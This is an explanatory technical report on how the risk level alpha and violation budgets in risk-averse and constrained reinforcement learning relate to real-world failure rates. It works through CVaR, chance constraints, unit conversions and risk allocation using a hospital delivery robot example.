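# Setting the risk level alpha and relating it to acceptable real-world failure rates

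## What a risk level and a failure rate are

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. Engineers who want a robot trained this way to be cautious usually set a number between 0 and 1. Most often this is the risk level, alpha, which sets the fraction of worst outcomes that the training works to improve. Sometimes it is a violation budget, delta, which is the allowed probability of breaking a safety rule. A failure rate, by contrast, measures how often something goes wrong over a given amount of use. An alpha of 0.05 does not mean at most five failures in a hundred, though it is easy to read it that way because all three numbers are small fractions concerning bad outcomes.

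### Policies, episodes, returns and costs

A robot that carries medicines and samples between hospital wards, for example, registers its state (position, speed, nearby obstacles) at every step and picks an action, such as a steering command. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions, so the robot may act differently when it encounters the same state again.

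An *episode* is one complete run, here one delivery. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, in the standard model, what happens in one episode does not change how the next one works. Each step brings a reward, and the sum of the rewards in an episode is the *return*. Many algorithms discount later rewards in this sum by multiplying each reward by gamma, a factor slightly below 1, once for every step that has passed.

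A *cost* measures harm or danger at each step, separately from the reward, which measures success. For instance, the cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The costs in an episode add up to a total cost, just as the rewards add up to a return. A *loss* is any outcome for which less is better, such as a total cost or a return with its sign reversed.

The same policy produces different returns and costs on different days because of chance events, such as a person stepping out of a doorway or a wheel slipping. Return and cost therefore have probability distributions, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the mean of each.

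### What a mean conceals

In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) used a small simulated maze with two routes to a goal. The long route always costs 4. The short route usually costs 2, but in some episodes a guard the agent cannot see stands on it and the cost is 20. The cost limit is 5. With a guard in 10% of episodes, the mean cost of the short route is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, below the long route's 4. With a guard in 15%, it is 4.7. Both means are within the limit and the short route earns more reward, so an algorithm that controlled only the mean cost settled on the short route in all ten training runs at each setting, even though each encounter with the guard costs four times the limit.

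That algorithm was working under an *expected-cost constraint*, the commonest safety requirement in the field:

E[C] ≤ d

Here C is the total cost of an episode, E denotes the mean, and d is the cost limit. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the episode, the mean cost equals the probability of failure. Kushwaha and colleagues say the mean cost is only "essentially" that probability, because discounting distorts it. With a discount factor gamma of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, an impact one minute into a delivery counts about 0.0024 times as much as an impact at the first step.

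Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, sharply criticizes the use of averages as a safety requirement. If the constraint concerns the safety of a structure, he asks, "who would be satisfied with it only being fulfilled on the average?" He grants that averages suit long-run operation in which ups and downs cancel out. High and low electricity bills cancel out this way, but a hundred deliveries without an accident don't offset an injury to someone on the next one.

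A *chance constraint* limits the probability of the bad event directly:

P(C > d) ≤ δ

The violation budget δ (delta) needs a unit, because a probability of 0.01 per step is a very different allowance from 0.01 per episode. In the maze, the short route breaks the limit in 10% or 15% of episodes, so a budget of 0.05 per episode rules it out. Rockafellar objects that such a constraint takes too little account of how bad a violation is. A guard who cost 6 and a guard who cost 20,000 would use up the budget equally fast. He also objects that the probability can jump as the decision changes and often lacks convexity, the bowl shape that lets an optimiser find the lowest point by moving downhill.

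### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two measures from finance describe the bad end of a distribution. *Value at risk* (VaR) at level alpha is the loss that outcomes exceed with probability alpha. Where the distribution has jumps, the exact definition for a loss L is

VaR(L) = the smallest z for which P(L ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α

A chance constraint is a limit on VaR, because P(C > d) ≤ δ holds exactly when the VaR of C at level δ is no more than d.

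*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction alpha of outcomes. With alpha at 0.05 and a thousand episodes, it is the average loss over the fifty worst episodes. CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level, so a limit on CVaR also limits VaR.

The maze shows how VaR and CVaR differ. Suppose the guard appears in 10% of episodes and alpha is 0.20. Only a tenth of episodes cost more than 2, so the VaR of the short route is 2. The worst fifth of episodes consists of the tenth with a guard, which cost 20, and another tenth without one, which cost 2, so the CVaR is 11. If the guard cost 200, the VaR would still be 2, but the CVaR would rise to 101. With the guard's cost at 20 and alpha at 0.05, every episode in the tail has a guard, so both measures equal 20. The calculation at 0.20 included only some of the episodes that cost 2 in the tail. Rockafellar gives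 this splitting as the correct procedure whenever many outcomes share one value, as they do when an episode either fails or doesn't.

CVaR would be awkward to optimise if one first had to find the VaR and then average beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed that difficulty with a formula that yields both at once:

CVaR(L) = min over c of { c + (1/α) · E[max(0, L − c)] }

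This works because a small increase in c raises the first term by that amount and reduces the second by that amount multiplied by P(L > c)/α. The two changes balance when P(L > c) = α, that is, when c is the VaR. The second term is then the average overshoot beyond the VaR among the worst outcomes, and adding it to the VaR gives the average loss in the tail. As a check, with α = 0.20 and c = 2, the expression equals 2 + 5 × 0.1 × 18 = 11.

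The expression is convex in c, and its mean can be estimated by averaging sampled outcomes, without knowing the distribution in closed form. An optimiser can also adjust c and the decision together. If the loss is convex in the decision, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's investment portfolios, the optimiser can reach the true minimum. Neural network policies lack this convexity. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) extends the formula to sequential decisions and proves that its algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, meaning policies that are better than similar ones.

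Training can use CVaR as the objective or as a constraint. When CVaR is the objective, alpha is the only risk setting. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction alpha, and improves the policy on those. At an alpha of 0.05, 95% of the episodes contribute nothing to the update. When CVaR is a constraint, CVaR(C) ≤ d, there are two settings, because alpha sets the size of the tail and d limits the average of C within it.

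Training may not find a policy that meets the constraint. McCarthy and colleagues tested an established CVaR-constrained algorithm on the maze with alpha at 0.05. It found the long route in six of ten runs when the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, and in three of ten when the guard appeared in 10%. In the other runs it got stuck and took neither route. Their own method, which explores more aggressively, found the long route in all ten runs at 15% and in eight of ten at 10%.

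### Which way alpha points

Papers use different letters for the risk level and differ on whether a smaller value means more or less caution. This report keeps the convention above, in which losses are bad and alpha is the size of the bad tail. A smaller alpha therefore means more caution, and an alpha of 1 gives the plain mean.

Rockafellar and Uryasev instead write beta for the share of outcomes outside the tail and alpha for the loss threshold. Their usual betas of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to alphas of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 in this report's notation. Chow and Ghavamzadeh use alpha for the confidence level, so a value near 1 is cautious. Authors who work with returns average the lower tail, because a low return is the bad outcome. Zeng and Dixit (2025) do this in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, where a small alpha is cautious.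 *Every minute counts* (2026), on the control of wind farms, uses beta for the same quantity, and *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) calls the average of the worst 5% of returns CVaR95.

The difference can change whether a route meets the risk limit. McCarthy and colleagues define CVaR as the average over the worst alpha fraction of costs, but the formula for their learned cost model averages over the worst 1 − alpha. With their alpha of 0.05, the definition gives the short route with a 10% guard a CVaR of 20, which is over the limit of 5. The second formula, as printed, averages over the worst 95% of episodes and gives about 3.9, so the route passes. Their account of the experiment fits the definition. A reader who copies an alpha from one paper into the code of another should first check which tail the code averages.

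### Reading the tail from a learned critic

A robot in the middle of a delivery has no list of finished episodes to sort, so many algorithms train a *critic*, a model that predicts from the present state how the rest of the episode will turn out. An ordinary critic predicts the mean future return or cost, while a *distributional critic* predicts the whole distribution. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) made the general case for this approach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two actions can have the same expected return and very different risks, which only a distributional critic can distinguish. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) links the popularity of such critics in safety work to the sparsity of costs, since most steps have zero cost and the information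 is therefore in the tail.

The usual output is a set of quantiles, which are values below which given shares of the outcomes fall. CVaR is then the average of the quantiles at the bad end. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for a four-legged robot to predict 32 quantiles of future safety cost, and set alpha to 0.05. Five percent of 32 is 1.6, which they rounded up to 2, so their CVaR is the mean of the two largest quantiles and covers 6.25% of the distribution.

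Bellemare and colleagues stress that this distribution describes randomness in the robot's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. An engineer's doubt about whether the simulated corridor resembles the real one, for example, is not part of it.

### Failure rates and the delivery robot

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the *exposure*, the amount of use over which they are counted, such as a number of steps, episodes or hours, or the lifetime of a fleet. A reader can learn little from the rate without knowing what counts as a failure and where the failures were counted. Ovinnikov and colleagues counted a simulated episode as a failure if the robot's torso touched anything with a force above one newton, and as a success if 40 seconds passed without such a contact. Policies trained with their method failed in 4.81% of episodes on a fairly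 hard mixture of terrain and in 6.69% on a harder one. Their alpha of 0.05 is close to the first rate but played no part in the count; they used it to help select the terrain on which the robot trained.

The *nominal* failure rate is the one the training setting or safety analysis implies, while the *realized* failure rate is the one people count in actual use. Zeng and Dixit observe that performance can differ from what engineers expect when conditions shift between training and deployment. Because nobody knows the deployment environment beforehand, they write, "any chosen risk level is likely to be miscalibrated".

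In the hospital robot example, each delivery is one episode and takes six minutes, so a robot completes ten episodes an hour. The robot makes ten decisions a second, which gives 3,600 steps per episode. A failure is a hard impact with a person. In training, the policy's probability of failure is 0.001 per episode, which is its nominal failure rate. At this rate, a supervisor who watched one robot make 100 deliveries over a ten-hour day would see no impact on about nine days in ten.

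The hospital group then buys 100 of these robots and runs each for ten hours a day, for a total of 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 deliveries a day. If the realized rate matches the nominal one, robots strike about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 people hard every day. Suppose the engineers trained the policy with alpha set to 0.05. What could the hospital have concluded from that setting about the ten impacts?

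## What alpha and a chance-constraint budget promise about failures

The hospital could not have concluded anything about the ten impacts from alpha alone. With an alpha of 0.05, there could be no impacts a day, ten, or hundreds. The number depends on whether the engineers used CVaR as an objective or as a constraint and, if as a constraint, on the cost limit they chose. For now, we assume that the engineers know the cost distribution exactly and that it stays the same in use, which excludes errors in a learned critic and changes in conditions.

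### The violation budget

The risk setting is itself a failure rate only in a chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ δ. If a hard impact has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and d is 0, a delivery breaks the limit exactly when the robot hits someone. A budget of 0.05 per delivery permits an average of 500 impacts in the hospital's 10,000 daily deliveries, and a budget of 0.001 permits ten. The robot's failure probability is 0.001, so it meets both. Because the budget limits a probability rather than a daily count, some days can have more impacts than the average. If impacts are independent, a fleet that averages ten a day will have fifteen or more on about one day in twelve without breaching a budget of 0.001.

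Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, consider chance constraints particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a collision with an obstacle. They also leave discounting out of their chance-constrained problem, because in engineering a later threat often matters as much as a present one. With discounting, an impact late in a delivery would count for almost nothing.

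Chance constraints are hard to work with, however. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, note that simulation may be the only way to check one, and that this takes too much computation when the budget is small. One general method instead requires the solution to satisfy the underlying constraint in every one of a large sample of random scenarios. For a convex problem with 200 decision variables, a budget of 0.01 and 99% confidence in the result, the formula they quote requires 285,063 scenarios. This computational burden and the lack of convexity that Rockafellar criticizes are a large part of the case for CVaR.

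### From a CVaR limit to a probability

A limit on CVaR implies a chance constraint, because VaR is never larger than CVaR and a limit on VaR is itself a chance constraint:

CVaR(C) ≤ d implies VaR(C) ≤ d, which means P(C > d) ≤ α

A second derivation shows where the implication loses precision. Pick any number c below d and consider the ratio max(0, C − c)/(d − c). It is never negative, and it is greater than 1 whenever C exceeds d, so its mean can't be smaller than the probability of exceeding d:

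P(C > d) ≤ E[max(0, C − c)] / (d − c)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most α for some c gives c + (1/α) · E[max(0, C − c)] ≤ d. Minimizing the left-hand side of this new inequality over c gives Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. A CVaR limit is therefore a chance constraint that uses the mean from the original right-hand side in place of the true probability. The mean is larger than the probability because an outcome far above d contributes much more than 1, and outcomes between c and d also contribute even though they are within the limit.

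Nemirovski and Shapiro call the result a convex conservative approximation. It is convex whenever the cost is convex in the decision, so an optimiser can handle it, and it is conservative because every decision that passes also satisfies the original chance constraint. They credit the idea to Rockafellar and Uryasev. Nemirovski and Shapiro also analyse a family of such bounds, each with another convex, non-decreasing function in place of the ratio, and show that the piecewise linear function behind CVaR gives the tightest bound.

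### How much slack the implication leaves

If training ends with CVaR exactly equal to d, the true probability of exceeding d is usually well below alpha. The size of the gap depends on the shape of the tail. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) derives formulas that can be used to calculate it.

If costs follow an exponential distribution, CVaR equals VaR plus the mean. The probability of exceeding a given cost falls by a factor of e, about 2.72, each time that cost rises by one mean, so the probability of exceeding CVaR is alpha/e. In a Pareto distribution with index 2, a standard model of heavy tails, CVaR is twice VaR. Doubling a cost divides the probability of exceeding it by four, so the probability of exceeding CVaR is alpha/4. In a normal distribution with an alpha of 0.05, VaR is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean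 and CVaR is 2.06, so the cost exceeds CVaR about 2% of the time.

| Distribution of cost | P(C > d) when CVaR = d | With alpha at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | alpha/2 | 0.025 |
| Normal | depends on alpha | about 0.020 |
| Exponential | alpha/e | 0.018 |
| Pareto, index 2 | alpha/4 | 0.0125 |

If the hospital's cost were the peak contact force in a delivery, an alpha of 0.05 would guarantee that no more than 500 deliveries a day exceeded the force limit on average. The average would be 184 with an exponential tail and 125 with the Pareto tail. An engineer who doesn't know the shape of the tail can rely only on the upper bound of 500.

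A policy that leaves the budget unused may be slower or more conservative than it needs to be. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2025) avoids this slack by constraining VaR itself, which it estimates from each new batch of experience. On three simulated navigation tasks, the resulting policies met the probability limit and earned more reward than the methods they were compared with.

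### What it means to exceed d

The implication concerns costs above d, but harm need not begin at d. In Samuelson and Yang (2018), *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, the cost at each step is the system's distance from a set of safe states. A CVaR limit of d then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − alpha at each step, that the system is no further than d from the safe set, but it still allows the system to leave the set by a smaller distance. Suppose the hospital wants its robot to keep half a metre from people and limits the CVaR of any intrusion to ten centimetres. A robot that always passed at forty centimetres would satisfy that constraint at every alpha while breaking the half-metre rule every time. Samuelson and Yang suggest shrinking the safe set by d first, so that the guarantee covers the original set. With d at zero, the constraint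 is absolute whatever the value of alpha, because a cost that is never negative can have a tail average of zero only if it is always zero.

Some methods change d during training. Zeng and Dixit constrain the CVaR of their four-legged robot's return to stay above d, which would ordinarily imply that the return falls below d with probability at most alpha. But at each update they move d 30% of the way towards the policy's current VaR. For returns, VaR lies above CVaR, so d tends to stay slightly above the CVaR the policy achieves. They intend this, because it keeps pushing the policy to improve its worst returns. This is a sensible way to train a robot, but the final d depends on the robot's own performance and doesn't correspond to a fall or a collision.

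### Buffered probability of exceedance

The *buffered probability of exceedance* of a cost limit d is the fraction of worst outcomes whose average equals d. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) treats it as the inverse of CVaR, which starts from the fraction and gives the average. CVaR at level alpha is at most d exactly when the buffered probability of d is at most alpha, so the alpha in a CVaR constraint is a limit on the buffered probability.

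In the maze with the hidden guard, the buffered probability is much higher than the ordinary one. The guard appears in 10% of episodes, so the true probability that the short route exceeds the limit of 5 is 0.10. Bringing the tail average down to 5 requires adding ordinary episodes until the tail holds 60% of all episodes, since (0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 2)/0.6 = 5. The buffered probability is therefore 0.60, and any CVaR constraint with alpha below 0.60 excludes the short route. If the total in episodes with the guard were 6 instead of 20, the true probability would still be 0.10, but the buffered probability would fall to about 0.13.

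*On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures* (Rockafellar and Royset, 2010) proposes the buffered failure probability as a replacement for the failure probability in structural engineering. It presents the measure's conservatism and its sensitivity to the degree of failure as advantages, and they are for a designer choosing between two bridges. But that sensitivity also means that the number isn't the frequency of any event a hospital could count, which is a drawback if the hospital wants to predict how many people its robots will hit.

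### All-or-nothing failures

Many safety costs have no degrees: the robot hits someone or it doesn't. Let the cost of a delivery be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, with p below alpha. The worst fraction alpha of deliveries then contains all the failures, which make up a share p of all deliveries, and enough harmless deliveries to fill the remaining alpha − p. Its average is

CVaR(C) = p/α

For the hospital robot this gives 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. The constraint CVaR(C) ≤ d, for any d below 1, becomes

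p ≤ α × d

The product of alpha and the limit determines which policies the constraint allows. The engineers could have capped the robot's failure probability at 0.001 by setting alpha to 0.05 and the limit to 0.02, alpha to 0.01 and the limit to 0.1, or alpha to 1 and the limit to 0.001. The last pair gives an ordinary expected-cost constraint. With alpha at 0.05 and the limit at 0.5, the constraint would have allowed a failure probability of 0.025, or 250 impacts a day.

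A smaller alpha therefore doesn't show that a robot is safer unless the limit is also known. A developer who advertises an alpha of 0.01 but sets the limit at 0.5 allows fifty impacts a day, five times as many as one who uses an alpha of 0.05 and a limit of 0.02. A limit of 1 or more has no effect at any alpha, because the cost cannot exceed 1.

The general implication from CVaR to probability still holds here, but it is very loose. With an alpha of 0.05 and a limit d of 0.02, it guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.05, while the constraint actually enforces a maximum of 0.001. The general bound is larger than the enforced one by a factor of 1/d, so the two almost match if engineers set the limit just below the cost of a failure. With a limit of 0.99, alpha is very nearly the permitted failure rate.

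### When CVaR is the objective

When engineers optimise CVaR directly, they set no limit on CVaR or on the failure rate. Training searches for the policy with the best tail average among those it can reach, so if all of those policies fail in a fifth of deliveries, the chosen one will too. Alpha only determines how training ranks policies, and a higher-ranked policy may fail more often than a lower-ranked one.

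The hospital robot could follow one of two policies. Policy A loses 10 points in 1% of deliveries, policy B loses 50 points in 0.1%, and neither loses points otherwise. At 10,000 deliveries a day, A fails 100 times and B fails 10 times.

| Alpha | Deliveries in the tail, out of 10,000 | CVaR of A's loss | CVaR of B's loss | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 0.005 | 50 | 10 | 10 | tie |
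| 0.001 | 10 | 10 | 50 | A |

At an alpha of 0.05, the tail is large enough to hold all the failures of either policy, so the policies are compared by total loss, and B does better with 500 points a day against A's 1,000. At 0.001, the tail holds only ten deliveries, all of them failures under either policy. A now does better because its failures are milder and its other ninety fall outside the tail, where they are not counted. An engineer who lowered alpha from 0.05 to 0.001 to be cautious would therefore choose A, which fails ten times as often as B.

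CVaR is meant to account for severity, which could justify preferring A because its failures are less severe. If 10 points stand for a bruise and 50 for a broken bone, a hospital might well prefer A. Rockafellar and Royset make a similar case with two designs for a structure that must carry a load of 100. In one, the strength follows a normal distribution with mean 150 and standard deviation 15. In the other, the strength has the same mean but never falls below 98.4. Both fail with probability 0.000429, so the failure probability alone doesn't distinguish them, but the first falls short by more than 2 units with probability 0.000263 and the second never does.

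That is a good argument against judging policies by failure rate alone, but alpha is still not a failure rate. It is also a weaker argument for A than it seems. At an alpha of 0.001, the objective weighs severity only within the day's ten worst deliveries. B does half as much total harm, measured in the same points. The case for A therefore depends on caring more about the worst few deliveries than about total harm, and on 50 points being the right score for a broken bone.

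The ranking can track failures even less closely when the objective is the CVaR of the whole return, which mixes safety with performance. At an alpha of 0.05, the robot's tail holds 500 deliveries a day, of which ten are impacts and 490 are just slow. If each impact lowers the return by 50 points, preventing all ten gains about 500 points, while speeding up every slow delivery enough to gain 2 points each gains 980.

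If failures are all-or-nothing and there are no other losses, the objective doesn't depend on severity and equals p/α when alpha is at least the failure probability p. Every alpha above the candidate policies' failure probabilities therefore ranks them the same way. If alpha is below all of those probabilities, the tail consists entirely of failures and its average is 1 for every policy, so training doesn't favor a robot that fails once in a thousand deliveries over one that fails once in a hundred.

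### Expected-cost limits

A limit on the mean cost is a limit on the failure rate when the cost is undiscounted and is either 0 or 1 for a whole episode, but most benchmarks define cost differently. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its cost typically rises by 1 for every step the robot spends in a hazardous area, and researchers usually set the limit at 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps.

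A mean of 25 restricts the distribution very little. A robot could spend 25 steps in a hazard in every episode, or spend every step of one episode in a hazard and none in the next 39. It could even exceed the limit in 25 episodes out of 26, with a cost of 26 in each of those and 0 in the other, and still average exactly 25. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that such limits treat rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, and propose a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row. For the hospital robot, which makes ten decisions a second, the customary limit would permit an average of two and a half seconds of unsafe proximity per delivery, but the number of impacts can't be calculated from that limit.

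*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a policy whose mean cost is within the limit but which usually exceeds it. An agent can move at each of two steps, and each move adds 1 to both the reward and the cost. The cost limit is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, but with probability 0.81 it moves twice and exceeds the limit.

Yang and colleagues' experiments show the same thing in a Safety Gym navigation task with a cost limit of 15. An algorithm that constrained the mean reached an average cost of 14.3 over 300 test runs, which was within the limit. But the worst tenth of the runs averaged 141.8, so those thirty runs accounted for about 99% of the total cost. When they constrained CVaR at an alpha of 0.1, the worst tenth averaged 14.3 and the overall mean fell to 1.4. The average return also fell, from 0.27 to −0.43.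 With alpha at 0.9, the policy easily satisfied its own constraint, but its worst tenth still averaged 31.4.

A strict enough limit on the mean cost also limits the probability of a high cost. If the cost is never negative, the probability that it reaches d is at most the mean divided by d. Holding the mean below 1.25, one twentieth of the customary limit, is therefore enough to keep the probability of a cost of 25 or more below 0.05. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a controller for home heating and car charging, instead subtracts an offset from d to get the limit on the mean. For an exactly known distribution, the offset in the paper's proof is half the range of possible costs divided by the square root of the budget. With any budget below 0.25, this offset is larger than the range,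 so a policy can pass only if d is higher than the largest possible cost. In training, the paper estimates the spread of episode costs from experience, which can make the offset small enough to use, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate.

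## Failures per step, per episode, per hour and per fleet

The hospital robot takes 36,000 steps and makes ten deliveries in an hour, and the fleet of 100 works 1,000 robot-hours a day. A budget of 0.001 therefore allows very different numbers of impacts depending on its unit:

| Unit of the 0.001 budget | Average impacts per robot-hour | Average impacts per day, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 36 | 36,000 |
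| Delivery | 0.01 | 10 |
| Robot-hour | 0.001 | 1 |
| Day of the whole fleet | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Safety standards specify the unit in which they measure failures. Aviation authorities, for example, use an average probability per flight hour, and some targets for automated cars cover a whole fleet. An alpha or violation budget of 0.05 with no stated unit can't be compared with either. The earlier pairing of an alpha of 0.05 with a cost limit of 0.02 capped the failure probability at 0.001 per episode. That allows one impact in 100 hours if an episode is a six-minute delivery, but one in less than three hours if an episode lasts ten seconds.

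### Converting between units

Suppose each episode fails with probability δ and the robot runs n episodes. The average number of failures is n × δ, whether or not the episodes are independent. The probability of at least one failure can't be larger than that average:

P(at least one failure) ≤ n × δ

This is the *union bound*, also called Boole's inequality, and it needs no independence either. If the episodes are independent, the robot gets through all of them with probability (1 − δ)^n, so

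P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − δ)^n

For continuous use, the corresponding formula has a failure rate λ per hour and an exposure of t hours:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − exp(−λ × t)

It holds if the rate is constant and doesn't depend on earlier failures.

A robot trained on ten-second episodes with a 1% failure budget per episode runs 360 episodes in an hour of continuous work. The budget therefore allows 3.6 failures an hour on average, or about one every 17 minutes. The union bound on the probability of at least one failure in the hour is also 3.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Both of the other formulas give a probability of 97%.

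When n × δ is small, the three formulas nearly agree. For one hospital robot's ten-hour day, the union bound gives 10% and the others give 9.5%. If failures are dependent, the actual probability can be much lower. Suppose one robot in the fleet has a badly mounted sensor and hits someone in 10% of its deliveries, while the other 99 never hit anyone. The fleet still averages ten impacts a day, but a robot picked at random has only a 1% chance of an impact that day. The average is enough to predict total injuries, but predicting how many robots will have no impacts also requires knowing how the failures cluster.

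Successive steps are dependent, since a robot heading for a person at one step is usually still heading for them at the next. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows that the failure rate per step can still settle to a constant. If the robot's next state depends only on its present state and action, and some further technical conditions hold, the probability of remaining safe for t steps approaches a constant multiplied by φ(x) × r^t, where φ(x) depends on the starting state x and r is the same for every start. In the paper's simulated grid, the chances of survival from three starting cells differed but eventually declined at the same rate. An hour of uninterrupted work may therefore carry a different risk of failure from 360 short episodes that each begin in a safe position.

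Jang and colleagues also observe that the probability of never failing over an unlimited horizon is typically zero, unless the system can be made safe with probability 1. A limit on the probability of ever failing would then rule out every policy, so a useful risk budget must specify a time horizon as well as a probability.

### Dividing an episode's budget among its steps

The operator of an underwater vehicle wants to limit the probability of losing it during a mission, not the probability at each instant. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) uses this example to explain why a planner has to turn a mission limit, δ, into limits for single steps. By the union bound, meeting any set of step limits that adds up to δ keeps the probability of losing the vehicle during the mission within δ.

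The simplest choice divides the total risk δ equally among the T steps, so each step gets δ/T. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) calls this uniform allocation generally conservative and improves on it by assigning no risk to obstacle constraints that the planner has switched off at a given step.

For the hospital robot, splitting the risk budget of 0.001 evenly over 3,600 steps allows a risk of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per step. If its position error follows a normal distribution, the robot must keep a margin of 5.0 standard deviations from an obstacle at every step. If the robot passes a narrow doorway in 100 of those steps, engineers can allocate 90% of the same total budget to them. The margin in the doorway then shrinks to 4.3 standard deviations, and the margin elsewhere grows to 5.4, which hardly restricts the robot in an open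 corridor.

Ono and Williams call this *risk allocation* and illustrate it with a racing car. A good driver goes close to the wall at corners, where doing so saves time, and stays well away from it on the straight. Their algorithm starts from the uniform split and plans a path. It then takes unused risk from steps where the path stays clear of its safety margin, gives it to steps where the path touches the margin, and plans again.

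They tested the algorithm in simulation on a vehicle that had to stay close to the seafloor of Monterey Bay for 20 steps, with a 5% limit on the probability of hitting it. An older method, which also spreads risk evenly, produced a plan that failed in fewer than one run in 100,000 and kept an average height of 99.3 metres. The plan with optimised allocation failed in 3.7% of runs and averaged 55.2 metres. Uneven allocation explains only part of this difference, because the older method also uses a looser bound than the union bound. A third method, which planned from 20 random samples, failed in 8.5% of runs, exceeding the limit.

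*Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, by Blackmore, Ono and Williams, applies chance constraints to vehicles that must steer around obstacles. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still relies on Boole's inequality to split a joint constraint into separate ones.

The more the violations overlap, the more of the budget the union bound wastes. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) compare three cases in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*. If no two violations can happen together, the bound is exact. If they are independent, a 1% budget gives a true failure probability of about 0.99%. If all N violations always happen together, the true probability is only 1/N of the budget. Ono and colleagues consider most practical problems closer to the first case, because a collision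 at one time step does not usually imply collisions at others.

That is reasonable for steps of five seconds but less so for a robot that makes ten or a hundred decisions a second. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that as a planner checks more points along a fixed path, the sum of the collision probabilities tends to infinity and the formula that assumes independence tends to 1, whatever the true probability. If the planner checks too few points, it can miss collisions between them, as *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) notes.

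### An episode budget as a per-step cost

Risk allocation suits a planner that can predict the distribution of the robot's position at each step. Reinforcement learning often has no such model. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead express the episode budget as a cost at each step and train policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. An episode has T + 1 steps, numbered from 0 to T, and the cost of a step is

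1 − δ/(T + 1) in an unsafe state, and −δ/(T + 1) in a safe one

The constraint requires the mean total cost to be zero or less. Without discounting, the δ/(T + 1) subtracted at each step adds up to δ, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. The constraint therefore limits the mean number of unsafe steps to δ. By the union bound, the probability of at least one unsafe step is no larger than that mean, so it is also at most δ. This holds even if the steps are not independent.

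The result is conservative when violations last for many steps. The humanoid makes 50 decisions a second, so half a second outside the safe set counts as 25 unsafe steps. If every unsafe episode contained 25 unsafe steps, a budget of 0.1 would permit a violation in only 0.4% of episodes.

Discounting works in the other direction and can be far more important. Mestres and colleagues found that a discount factor γ below 1 worked better in practice, but it makes late violations count for less. They prove that the probability of a violation is then at most δ × κ, where

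κ = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T + 1) × (1 − γ) × γ^T)

With T = 500 and γ = 0.99, γ^T is 0.0066 and κ is about 30, so a nominal guarantee of 1% weakens to about 30%. A policy can reach this weaker bound. If its only danger were in the last step, it could fail there with a probability of 30% and still satisfy the constraint, whereas the constraint would limit that probability to 0.2% if the only danger were in the first step.

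Dividing the allowance δ/(T + 1) by κ restores the full guarantee but makes the constraint stricter. An engineer who wanted to guarantee 1% would train with a nominal budget of about 0.033%.

The experiments used γ = 0.99 and ten-second episodes. For the humanoid, with a budget of 0.1 and about 500 steps, the proved bound is about 3. The drone makes 100 decisions a second, which raises κ to about 2,300, so with a budget of 0.05 the bound is about 115. Neither bound rules anything out, because a probability can't exceed 1, so the evidence for safety has to come from the measurements.

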